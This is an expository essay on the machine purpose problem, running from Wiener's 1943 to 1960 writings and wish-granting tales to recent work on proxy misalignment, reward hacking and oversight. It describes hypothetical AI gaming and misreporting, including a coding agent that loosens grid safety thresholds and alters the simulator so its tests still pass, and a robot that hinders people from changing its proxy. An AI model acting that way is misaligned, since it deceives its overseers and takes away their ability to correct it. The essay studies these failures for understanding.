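# Early statements of the machine purpose problem, from Wiener to the 2000s

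## Stated purpose and intended purpose

The machine purpose problem is the risk that a machine will defeat people's intentions by achieving the goal they gave it. The *stated purpose* is the goal, rule or score that the machine receives and acts on. The *intended purpose* is what the people who set the goal wanted to happen, which they cannot give to the machine directly. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article, he warned that people who cannot interfere effectively with a machine had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats his warning as an early version of what AI researchers now call value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in keeping with human values.

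Two scores make the problem exact. Let U(x) be the worth of an outcome x by the intended purpose, and V(x) its worth by the stated one. A machine that works perfectly brings about the outcome with the highest V among those it can find. Call that outcome m. The cost to the machine's owners is then

cost = (highest attainable U) − U(m).

In practice V is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure, as exam marks stand in for learning.

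### A small example

Suppose a city that wants good roads puts a machine in charge of repairing them. Surveying roads is slow, so the city scores the machine on complaints about potholes, with fewer complaints giving a higher V. The figures below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | V (few complaints) | U (good roads) |
|---|---|---|
| Crews keep to the present schedule | 40 | 40 |
| Crews fill the most-reported potholes first | 70 | 65 |
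| Crews resurface weak streets before they break up | 80 | 90 |
| The complaints line rings at a desk where nobody sits, and crews stay in the depot | 100 | 10 |

A machine that can only reorder the crews' jobs will send them to the most-reported potholes, raising U from 40 to 65. A machine that can also plan resurfacing will choose it, raising U to 90, the best attainable. A machine that also controls the city's telephones will disconnect the complaints line. V is then perfect, but the cost is 80, and the roads are worse than they would be without the machine.

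The machine that only reorders jobs also falls short, by 25 points, but this loss comes entirely from weak search, since it found no option with a higher U than the one it delivered. The machine with the telephones could have chosen resurfacing but rejected it because a dead telephone line scored higher on V. Only this second kind of loss belongs to the purpose problem. Better search removes the first kind and, past some point, starts to produce the second.

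What happened to the complaints line is an example of what researchers call *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the stated purpose in a way that defeats the intended one. People worried about this problem long before the term existed. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the system learns from a numerical reward or when people score it on one.

### What the size of the harm depends on

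The owners' loss depends on how far V departs from U, how widely the machine searches, and whether people can see and stop it in time.

The difference between V and U matters at the outcome the machine picks, and an average over all outcomes can hide it. In the table, V and U are within ten points of each other in three of the four outcomes. A city that had checked its measure against only those three would reasonably have concluded that complaints track road quality very well. If V were always exactly double U, the two could differ by a lot, but this would do no harm because both would rank the same outcome highest.

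V often departs from U because the designers left something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, the robot's proxy covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. One worked example is a system that recommends videos or posts. U is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes may total at most 100. The designers score the system on revenue and engagement quality alone. U rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly. Under these formulas, the highest possible U is 20, with 5 on each attribute. The proxy is highest with about 7.1 on each of the two scored attributes and 0 on the other two, which makes U about 14.1.

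Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the outcome can be much worse. Under certain conditions, a machine that pursues any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough will push U below any given level. Loosely, moving the world too far in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The theorem concerns a machine that never stops pursuing its proxy, so a crude proxy could still be useful for a while.

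How long a stated purpose can pass for the intended one depends on how well the machine can search for ways to achieve it. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that a hammer or a pencil cannot respond to its surroundings at all. AI systems can learn new links between situation and action, some of which surprise their designers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the point mathematically. It compares two robots that are useless to their owners because nothing in their design reflects what people want. The first is a humanoid controlled by an untrained neural network, and it falls over and lies there harmlessly. The second is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary reward, which makes it competent enough to be dangerous, and it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise.

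Their more down-to-earth illustration, also hypothetical, is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. The utility company scores it on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the system triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This improves its score but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would do little damage in the same job, because it could hardly write code that the company would accept.

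The company can forbid tampering with thresholds and simulators, and Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can usually patch any failure they have identified. Their theorem is about the failures nobody has identified yet. It sets a lower limit on how much information about U the designers must put into V before a very capable machine is safe. The limit is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers need to pick out. That number is large because the designers do not know beforehand which outcomes the machine will be able to reach. If any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, they need to pick out something like a million safe outcomes.

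The basic proof assumes that the machine can't infer the worth of one outcome from the worth of another, which is false of human preferences. A blackout in March, for example, is about as bad as a blackout in April. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to a world where outcomes come in clusters of equal worth, and argue that the number of fallbacks stays large if similar outcomes are about equally reachable. They leave richer kinds of generalisation to later work, so the theorem applies less to real systems than its form suggests. They also note that most reward hacking in the literature has been benign, and prove that the owners do better with a machine than without one if it has a suitable proxy, which may carry very little information about U, and the right limit on its capabilities. The resurfacing plan in the table is an example of this second result.

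The harm also depends on how soon people notice the problem. If someone at city hall rings the complaints line on Monday and gets no answer, the city loses a few days of repairs. If city hall looks only at the number of complaints, it sees a record low and takes this for success. People who monitor a machine through V alone cannot see when V and U diverge. They need another way to check U before the damage is permanent.

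Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model such a check. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and send the robot either a new proxy or an OFF signal. If the robot is the worst possible kind, one that ruins an omitted attribute for a slightly higher score, people's best policy is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. People can guarantee themselves a gain if the robot sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so increases the scored ones, and if it changes the world slowly compared with the time they take to react. To do this, they score at each check whatever matters most to them at that moment. The guarantee fails if the robot hinders people from changing the proxy. It also depends on the generous assumption that people see the whole state of the world at every check.

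### What the cyberneticians meant by purpose

Correcting an action by comparing its results so far with the goal is called *feedback*. During the Second World War, Wiener had based an account of purpose on it with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the account grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of a purposeful system as one that keeps reducing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one.

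In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose by considering only what goes into an object and what comes out of it, leaving aside its inner structure. ("Teleology" is the explanation of things by their ends.) They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. They conceded that this definition was vague. It does not require the object to be conscious, and it covers both a cat and a torpedo.

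Not every machine is purposeful in how it operates. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock has a use, but its hands move towards no final condition. A gun can serve its holder's purpose, but the holder can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, pursues a goal as part of how it runs.

Such a machine is guided by negative feedback, which means it acts on the difference between its current state and its goal. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of control devices, explains the principle with the cistern of a flush toilet. After a flush the float sinks and opens a valve, the incoming water lifts the float, and the float shuts the valve at the set level. Rosenblueth and colleagues were equally interested in where feedback fails. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from its eyes to reach its muscles in time to change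 the movement. A machine that chases a moving light and overshoots badly will swing back too hard, overshoot by more, and finally miss. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

Philosophers attacked the definition. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed among other things that under it a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. They described a car that follows a man down a road to run him over, and asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a driver steers the car or a set of sensors and controls does. The critics whose arguments Nahas (2025) revives in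 *Organisms as Agents* consider the difference crucial, because they hold that a goal must begin with an agent whose goal it is, and that an artifact has only the purpose its maker or user gives it.

The machine purpose problem does not depend on whether torpedoes have purposes of their own, but the critics had noticed a real gap in the 1943 definition, which has no place for U. An observer who infers a machine's goal from its behaviour will find V, because V is what steers the machine. U exists only in the people who built or launched it. Suppose a torpedo homes on engine noise and the nearest engine belongs to the ship that fired it. The torpedo will sink that ship even though its feedback works flawlessly. Better feedback inside the machine makes it better at achieving V, but bringing V closer to U requires people to compare the results with what they wanted and make corrections.

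### Malfunction, malice and misuse

A machine malfunctions when it fails at its stated purpose. The light-chasing machine that swings ever more wildly and misses is an example. Both V and U are low, and repair helps. The torpedo that sinks its own ship has the purpose problem, because it achieves its stated purpose (V is high) but not its intended one (U is low). An engineer who inspects such a machine against its specification finds nothing to fix, and an upgrade may well make matters worse.

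A malicious machine would aim at harm, in effect seeking the lowest U it can find. Marklund and colleagues include such a machine in their model for comparison, and note that it would typically produce far worse outcomes than the catastrophes they study. Those catastrophes can happen without hostility, because the great majority of possible outcomes in the model are worth next to nothing to people, and a powerful machine that aims at something other than U will probably bring about one of them.

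Misuse is a conflict between people. The car that runs a man down does what the person who set its course wanted, so V and that person's U agree, and stating the goal more carefully would only make the car kill more reliably. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, in a passage that Gabriel and Ghazavi quote, writes of people who "perhaps inadvertently" give machines objectives imperfectly aligned with their own, and this inadvertence distinguishes the purpose problem from misuse. Which of the two a case falls under depends on whose U is meant. A mayor who cared only about a low complaint count before an election would be pleased with the dead telephone line, and the residents' grievance would be with the mayor.

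## Wish-granting tales, and Wiener's first use of them to 1954

Wiener explained the purpose problem to general readers through old stories about magic, in which somebody calls on a powerful agency and comes to regret it. The moral people often draw from such stories, "be careful what you wish for", fits only two of the four tales below, which are about a wish that somebody should have chosen or worded better. Of the other two, one is about an order that nobody can cancel and one is about an enemy.

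### Four tales and four failures

In the eleventh book of Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem of about 8 AD, King Midas looks after the god Bacchus's old companion Silenus and brings him home. Bacchus offers him any gift he likes. Midas asks that whatever his body touches should turn to gold, and Bacchus grants it, sorry that he did not ask for something better. At first Midas is delighted. He turns a twig, a stone, a clod of earth and his own doorposts to gold. Then his servants lay the table, and the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. Rich and starving, he admits that he has done wrong and begs for release. Bacchus sends him to wash at the source of the river Pactolus, and the water takes the power from him. (The daughter who turns to gold comes from Nathaniel Hawthorne's retelling of 1851. Ovid has no such scene.)

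Bacchus does exactly what Midas asked for and, at that moment, wanted, so the fault lies in Midas's choice. Aristotle made this point in the *Politics* more than three centuries before Ovid, citing Midas to show that it is absurd to call something wealth if a man can have plenty of it and still die of hunger. Midas used gold as a proxy for being well off, so V measured only gold and left out the food that U also depended on.

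Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) reworks a story by the Greek satirist Lucian. While the sorcerer is out, his apprentice uses one of his master's spells to make an old broom fetch water from the river for a bath. Soon the tub and every bowl are full, and the apprentice realizes he has forgotten the word that turns the servant back into a broom. He splits it with an axe, and both halves get up and fetch water. The flood rises until the sorcerer comes home and orders the brooms into their corner.

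The apprentice's order was sound, since he wanted a bath and the broom filled one. U rose with each bucket until the tub was full, then fell with each one after that. He could have said "until the tub is full", but the sorcerer evidently uses the same spell without flooding his house, because he knows the word that stops the broom. A reliable way to stop an agent makes up for a good deal of careless wording, which is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the people in their model an OFF signal. The apprentice has to improvise one during the emergency, and when he splits the broom with an axe, both halves carry water and the flow doubles.

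W. W. Jacobs published "The Monkey's Paw" in 1902. A soldier back from India shows Mr and Mrs White a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three men. At his son Herbert's suggestion, Mr White wishes for two hundred pounds, enough to pay off the house. The next day a man from Herbert's employer visits to tell the Whites that Herbert has died in the machinery and that the firm, while denying any liability, is offering them two hundred pounds. Some days later Mrs White makes her husband wish their son alive again, and that night something knocks at the door. Mr White, who has seen the body, makes his third wish while his wife struggles with the bolt. When she opens the door, the road is empty.

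Mr White wished for two hundred pounds without saying how the money should come. He would have refused at once to get it through Herbert's death, but it never crossed his mind to rule that out. A more careful man could have wished for two hundred pounds without harm to Herbert, but he would then have had to think of Mrs White, the neighbours and whatever else he took for granted. The tale fits machines badly in one respect, because the paw's wishes turn out badly by design. The holy man who enchanted it wanted to teach people that they meddle with fate to their sorrow, whereas the pothole machine was not built to teach a lesson.

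In the tale of the fisherman and the jinni, from the *One Thousand and One Nights*, a poor fisherman nets a brass jar that bears the seal of Solomon. When he opens it, a jinni comes out and tells him to choose how he will die. The jinni explains that during his first centuries in the jar he swore to make his rescuer rich, and later to grant him three wishes. Nobody came, and in his fury he swore to kill whoever let him out. The fisherman replies that he can't believe so large a creature fitted into so small a jar. The jinni climbs back in to prove it, and the fisherman puts the stopper back on.

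The danger in this encounter comes from the jinni's malice, not from a badly worded wish, since no one makes a wish. The jinni wants to kill the fisherman and knows that he would rather live, so clearer instructions would not protect him. The fisherman saves himself by outwitting the jinni, though he would have been safer if he had left the jar alone.

### How Midas came to stand for machines

*The Eccentric Genius Whose Time May Have Finally Come (Again)* (2018), an essay on Wiener, opens with the broomsticks, genies and monkey's paws that he used as images of technology out of control. Midas, who has since become one of the most familiar figures in writing about AI, does not appear in Wiener's 1960 article or in the pages of his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) that retell the tales.

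The story of King Midas had been applied to machine objectives by November 2014 at the latest, when Stuart Russell commented on a debate about AI in the online magazine *Edge*. He considered a system that optimises a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them and k is smaller than n. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because it can sacrifice anything the objective leaves out to do better on the objective. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later modelled this case.

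Russell likened the effect to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the Midas story in a 2015 TED talk, including how Midas turned his daughter to gold. Russell told it in his own TED talk in 2017, and he titled a section of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) "The King Midas Problem".

The Midas story illustrates how a machine can do harm without being hostile or broken, since Bacchus bears Midas no ill will and the touch never malfunctions. It shows this more clearly than the other three tales. But it also makes the problem look milder than it is.

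When Midas repents, the god who gave him the power gladly takes it back. People who regret the purpose they gave a machine can count on such a remedy only if they have kept some means of correcting it. Midas also discovers his mistake quickly, because the harm falls on him and he notices it when he sits down to eat. Wiener argued in his 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that with a fast machine, criticism may come too late to matter.

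A third difference is that the golden touch does not search for new ways to make gold. It follows one fixed rule and does not improve with practice, so Midas could have foreseen the trouble by considering how he would eat. His story therefore suggests that a wiser king would have been safe, whereas the theorem of Marklund and colleagues suggests that care alone would not be enough with a very capable machine. The monkey's paw is closer to such a machine in this respect, because it reaches the result Mr White named by a route he had not imagined.

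### "The Machine Age", 1949

Wiener's first known use of the tales for this purpose is in a 1949 essay that stayed out of print for more than sixty years. The *New York Times* had invited him, a year after his book *Cybernetics*, to describe what the ultimate machine age would be like. Markoff recounts in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (2013) why the newspaper never ran the article. Its Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft, so Wiener wrote a second. An editor then asked for the first one again to combine the two. Wiener, who was by then travelling in Mexico, answered that getting the draft out of his office would annoy several people and that he would rather drop the whole thing. In December 2012, Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar studying the philosopher Karl Popper, came across the second draft in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology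 (MIT). Markoff printed long excerpts the following year. The essay can hardly have influenced anyone who wrote about AI before then, but it shows that Wiener was already thinking along these lines in 1949.

In *The Machine Age*, Wiener (1949) discussed arithmetic before giving his warning. A person who multiplies on paper follows memorised rules. A person with an abacus follows the same rules by sliding balls along a wire, and a desk calculator has the rules built into its mechanism. The electronic computer differs from the desk calculator only in its speed and the complexity of its connections. Wiener argued that the machine does not replace true thought at any of these stages, because the elementary steps were already routine.

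He then described a computer connected to a factory. Gauges, thermometers and photoelectric cells supply it with numbers, and its output turns shafts, heats boilers and lets chemicals into tanks. Other gauges provide feedback on what this equipment actually did. Wiener expected such machines to allow factories to run with almost no employees. The program, which he called the "taping", sets the sequence of operations. He added that engineers could make learning possible by letting the machine's own performance and outside events change the taping.

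Wiener thought such a machine was limited first by people's understanding of "the objects to be attained", and then by their understanding of each stage of the process and their ability to combine the stages logically. Roughly speaking, he thought a machine could do anything that people can do in a clear and intelligible way. If he was right, the choice of goal becomes the weak point as engineers master the methods. Near the end, he concluded that such machines would do what people ask of them, and "not what we ought to ask".

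The word "ought" makes this broader than the difference between a stated and an intended purpose. Wiener meant both that a man may ask for something other than what he wants and that he may ask for what he wants and be wrong to want it. He believed that people with the power to get what they want are more likely to use it wrongly than rightly, and stupidly than intelligently, and he thought folk tales were a far better guide to this than sociology. His example was Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". In Wiener's retelling, the father wishes away a ghost at the end, although Jacobs never shows who or what is knocking at the door.

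Wiener next warned about machines that learn from experience. Every degree of independence that people give such a machine, he wrote, is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He compared the machine to a genie that will not willingly go back into the bottle, and said that people have no reason to expect it to be well disposed to them. The paw does too exactly what Mr White told it, whereas a machine like the genie may not do what anyone tells it. Wiener moved from one danger to the other within a paragraph and did not say how they were related. His harshest words in 1949 were about what the machines would do to factory workers. He foresaw "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if employers went on valuing people as they did.

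### Two editions of one book

Readers first met these ideas at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), the popular book that followed *Cybernetics*. Wiener wrote it to explain what machines might do in fields that people had thought purely human, and to warn against exploiting those possibilities selfishly. He revised the book in 1954. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian, compared the two versions in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of the second.

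In 1950 Wiener called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings" in organisations where every order comes from above and none returns, which he saw as an ideal of fascists, strong men in business and government. In 1954 he reorganised it around the American physicist Willard Gibbs and the idea that science describes a world of probabilities instead of certainties. He added material on recent machines by other researchers, such as W. Ross Ashby. He cut passages on American dependence on foreign oil, copper and tin, a warning about carcinogens in synthetic food, and most of an angry ending that described the FBI as a political censor and congressional committees as part of a new inquisition.

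Heims missed the bluntness of the first version and connected its loss with the politics of 1954, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, faced hearings as a supposed security risk. He was not surprised that a publisher would then prefer a focus other than the misuse of technology for profit, and he doubted that Wiener had cared much about the revision. But Wiener's own mood had also changed a little. In a paragraph he added to the chapter on industry, Wiener reported two large meetings with business managers, many of whom had recognised the social dangers of automation, and said he was no longer as thoroughly pessimistic as in 1950.

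In the revision, Wiener kept his contrast between "know-how", the ability to accomplish purposes, and "know-what", the ability to decide what those purposes should be. In the closing pages of the 1950 edition, he "again" blames America's troubles on its worship of know-how at the expense of know-what, so he must have drawn the contrast earlier in that edition too. In 1954 he illustrated it with a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. It was clear within a week or two that the man loved the mechanism and had no interest in the music. Wiener found this admirable in a schoolboy but worrying in someone on whom a country's future depends.

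### The chess machine and the governing machine

The tales come in the tenth chapter of the 1954 edition, where Wiener turned from hearing aids and artificial lungs to machines with "very sinister possibilities". He began, to his own amusement, with chess. He wrote that a machine that plays legal but bad chess is easy to build, while building a perfect one is hopeless because the number of combinations grows too fast. A machine between these extremes would examine every possibility for two moves ahead and pick the line that ends in the best position by some fairly simple method of evaluation. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had improved on this with an evaluation that included how well each side controlled the board and protected its pieces. His machine would also look further ahead when a position was unstable, for instance during a check. Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that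 it could play at a high amateur level and perhaps at a master's.

He said that a better machine would keep its past games on tape and learn from them. How well it played would depend on its opponents, and a poor choice of opponents could ruin it, as the wrong riders can ruin a horse. He then distinguished two ways designers can determine what such a machine does. A *preference* is a statistical leaning towards some behaviour that leaves other behaviour possible, while a *constraint* permanently fixes a feature of the machine's behaviour. If the machine can learn and its designers have not built in the rules of chess as constraints, it may turn "without notice" into a machine that does "a totally different task".

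This is the most exact warning in the chapter, though Wiener gave it only a few lines. It applies well beyond chess. The city that scored its road machine on complaints assumed the telephone line would stay connected, but nothing in the machine's design ensured this. Wiener's remedy is to decide what must never change and build that into the machine. This works for chess, whose rules fill a page or two, but nobody has a complete set of rules for repairing a city's roads or running a country.

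Wiener next discussed using machines to run countries. Shannon had suggested that the chess machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations, and Wiener warned his readers to take the suggestion seriously. He then quoted at length from a review of *Cybernetics* that a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had published in *Le Monde* on December 28, 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information on such things as production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation would most probably develop. The state that owned it would become the best-informed player in every game of public life. That state could beat any other player without violence, by offering a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation.

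Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. He compared human affairs to a game whose rules are incomplete and keep changing, partly because the players react to the results. His example was the failure of the Gallup Poll in the 1948 American election. As far as he could see, prediction would become stable only if most players were ignorant, so that a skilled player could exploit them and perhaps paralyse their awareness, or if they had enough good will to leave their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. He feared a world state in which deliberate injustice might be the only possible condition for "the statistical happiness of the masses", and wrote that it would be worse than hell to any clear mind.

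Wiener answered that the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. It had less than a thousandth of a person's independent purposive behaviour, and it could not yet cope with the vast range of probability in human affairs. The danger he saw was that a person or group would use such machines to control everybody else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had conceived them. He thought both sides of the Cold War had already begun to do so, using game theory. On this reading, the problem is misuse by rulers who get what they want.

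Dubarle's text supports a second reading that Wiener does not address in his answer. "Statistical happiness" and stability are both proxies, and a government can raise both by making its citizens duller and easier to predict. A ruler who sincerely wanted people to live well, and who judged success by those measures, could arrive at the same world state without having wanted it. Dubarle does not say this outright. He pictures a skilled exploiter, or privileged players to whom the public leaves its decisions. But the pressure he describes comes from the conditions for accurate prediction, so it would act on a benevolent planner too.

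### Literal-minded machines and learning machines

Wiener moved from the governing machine to "know-what" and then to childhood stories, which teach that anyone who finds a djinnee (his spelling of "jinni") in a bottle had better leave it there. In a Brothers Grimm tale, the fisherman who asks heaven for too many favours on his wife's behalf ends up exactly where he started. Wiener saw such stories as a child's version of Greek tragedy, in which people can achieve great things only by defying the gods and must suffer for it. He complained that Americans had lost this sense of danger, and predicted that a modern American would accept a machine's skilful decisions without asking much about the motives and principles behind them. Sooner or later, Wiener thought, that person would end up like the father in "The Monkey's Paw". In Wiener's telling, the father wishes for one hundred pounds, half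 the sum in Jacobs's story.

He then sorted decision-making machines by the two tales. A machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded", like the paw. Wiener warned people not to let it decide their conduct unless they have first examined the laws of its action and know fully that it will act on principles they can accept. A machine that learns is like the djinnee, and is "in no way" obliged to decide as its owners would have, or even in a way they find acceptable. He wrote that a man who hands his responsibility to either kind of machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

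The demand for prior examination makes sense for a machine with fixed rules, at least if they are few enough for someone to follow through. It is much weaker for a machine that learns, because the machine's rules may change after its owners examine them. Wiener treated learning as a separate danger for this reason.

But the two kinds are less separate than the tales suggest. A machine that learns still needs a criterion for judging what it has learned. The chess machine may change its tactics after every game, but it keeps those that win games or improve its score, and it applies that criterion as literally as the paw granted Mr White's wish. Because learning changes the machine's tactics but not its criterion, it can depart from what its owners would have done without defying them, by finding a better way to satisfy the criterion they gave it. Wiener's division has no place for a machine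 that follows its score literally but finds new ways to raise it.

The comparison to the djinnee is also misleading because it makes Wiener sound as though he predicted that machines would hate people. In the *Nights*, the djinnee has sworn to kill his rescuer, but Wiener claimed only that a learning machine has no obligation to please anyone. His argument works even if the machine is merely indifferent.

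A few pages earlier Wiener had written that the danger to society comes "from what man makes of" the machine rather than from the machine itself. That seems to conflict with his description of a machine under no obligation to its owners. His emphasis on responsibility partly reconciles the two, since people decide whether to hand over their decisions. He also extended the warning to organisations that treat people as cogs and levers. Bureaus, armies and corporations are machines of flesh and blood, he wrote, and like machines of metal they will never give the right answers to people who do not ask the right questions. In the 1954 book, Wiener advises examining the principles of machines that take instructions literally before trusting them. His only advice about learning machines is to keep the responsibility for their decisions, and he gives no method for doing so while the machines go on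 changing.

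## Wiener's 1960 article in Science

Wiener gave a lecture on 27 December 1959, at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, with an argument that covered both machines that follow instructions literally and machines that learn. The association's journal *Science* published it on 6 May 1960 as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", an article of less than four pages.

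In the article, Wiener grouped the monkey's paw and the djinnee, which he had earlier kept apart, with the sorcerer's apprentice as tales of magic that carries out instructions literally. His most serious example was a machine that learns and also carries out its instructions literally.

### Originality and the checkers machines

Wiener began by entirely rejecting an opinion he attributed to "the man in the street", that machines cannot be original because they produce only what somebody has put into them. People often took this to mean that a machine must stay under the control of its makers, who could step in at any time and change its policy. On these grounds they dismissed the English novelist Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century suggestion that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, while those of 1960 had begun to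 do some thinking and communicating, so the old assumptions no longer held.

The opinion conflates the claim that machines have no originality with the claim that people can stop them. A boulder rolling down a hill has no originality, but the man who pushed it can't stop it. So even if machines had no originality, their makers might still be unable to control them. Wiener argued against each claim separately. His evidence for originality came from checkers (draughts), and his case against control rested mostly on machines' speed.

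Wiener thought perfect play was as hopeless in checkers as in chess, and doubted that it would be the best policy against an opponent who also had limits. He gave the example of Admiral Nelson, who drove the continental fleets off the seas because he judged from their record how inexperienced they were. Had Nelson assumed a perfect enemy, he would have fought long and indecisive battles. Practical players, human or mechanical, work from incomplete evaluations and experience.

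The simplest game machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, and picks the legal move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops playing from time to time to review its past games. It works out which weights would best have matched the games won as opposed to those lost or drawn, then resumes play with the new weights. A trick that beat it earlier may then fail. Wiener reported that learning checkers machines clearly outplayed their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, though they were clumsy in the endgame because they kept the same strategy when few pieces were left. Chess machines played like fair amateurs. His friends in the field expected machines to reach master level at chess in 10 to 25 years, and they reached it in about 23.

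Wiener concluded that the checkers machines had escaped from the "completely effective control" of the man who made them. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, disputed Wiener's interpretation of it. Wiener's phrase overstates what the example shows. A programmer who loses to his machine can still turn it off, and the machine is winning the game he wanted it to win, so the stated purpose V and the intended purpose U agree. But he can no longer predict which moves it will make, only that it will try to do well by its criterion. The criterion therefore matters more than it does in a machine with fixed rules, where a designer can also check the moves.

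Wiener did not think that machines had overtaken people in general. He ranked ways of making policy in levels, an idea he borrowed from Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types. A machine with a rigid policy belongs to the lowest level, and one that improves its policy through learning belongs to the next. He expected the human brain to remain better than machines at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising. The rest of his argument does not depend on machines being more intelligent than their owners.

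### Criticism that arrives after the harm

Wiener conceded that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late. Machines act far faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of operations, so a machine can finish its task long before anybody understands how it worked. Even correct criticism may then have no effect. He compared the machine's owner to a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react to what he sees. Wiener therefore wanted people's understanding of a machine to develop in step with its performance.

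The condition for useful interference is

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is permanent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the driver is travelling at 20 metres a second when a wall appears 25 metres ahead. The car will reach the wall in 1.25 seconds, but he needs 1.5 seconds to see it, decide and press the brake. He will hit the wall even if his brakes are excellent and his decision is right. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, quotes Wiener's car example while discussing a possible "singularity" for humans. Wiener's point is more ordinary, since the car in his example is not more intelligent than its driver.

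The same inequality now troubles people who give long tasks to AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human involvement. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000, and asks how the user could monitor the agent or intervene. Kolt argues that traditional monitoring might fail if agents work at unprecedented speed and scale or act in surprising ways. Wiener had argued in 1960 that machines could act both quickly and surprisingly, citing a checkers program as evidence.

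### The war game

Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would program the pushing of the button in a "push-button war", and suspected that militaries already used automata that did not learn. A learning machine needs experience, but real wars cannot supply it, because enough wars to train the machine would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change in the meantime. The machine would have to learn from a war game, as officers do. Wiener wrote that if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine is more than likely to win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of everything its owners care about, including national survival.

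Wiener did not describe how the game was scored. Suppose, for illustration, that it awards a point for each enemy base destroyed, deducts a point for each base lost, and ignores cities because nobody thought to score them. A first strike that destroys nine enemy bases, loses four, and burns every city on both sides scores 5, while holding fire scores 0. A machine that has played the game ten thousand times will strike first, and generals who judge it by its score will conclude that it has become very good at war.

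A separate danger is that the game misrepresents the enemy, in which case the machine might lose the real war. A more accurate simulation would help with that, but not with the omission of cities from the score. The simulation could show cities burning in full detail and the score would still be 5. The generals could add cities to the score once they noticed the omission. But no cities burn during training, and the generals cannot fight the real war again, so they have to find the omission by thinking about it.

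### The intelligent slave

Wiener then turned from the war machine to slavery. He called it bad because it is cruel, and self-contradictory for a different reason. A master wants his slave to be intelligent, so that he can help, but also subservient. Wiener wrote, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers owned by duller Romans must have directed their masters more than they obeyed them. He argued that Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines become more efficient and operate at a higher psychological level.

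The comparison is weaker than it looks if it depends on what the slave wants. A Greek captive had a life of his own to protect and every reason to resent his owner, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine has either. A better version, which does not need resentment, is that an intelligent helper is useful because he finds steps his master would not have found. The master loses most of that benefit if he insists on understanding and approving each step, but he gives up control over the steps if he does not examine them. A machine only has to be good at its work to put its owner in the same position.

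Even this version does not prove that the two qualities always conflict. A helper could choose his means freely while remaining entirely faithful to what his master wants, and the master might be content with that. In that case, the danger depends on whether the machine pursues U or only V, so the slave argument reduces to the purpose problem.

### Ataxia and the bottle factory

Wiener continued that when a machine is programmed to find its own policy, its designer and operator lack an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. They may therefore fail to foresee harm outside the frame of the game in time to prevent it. Being able to change the machine's course is not enough, because human action works by feedback and people need information to act on.

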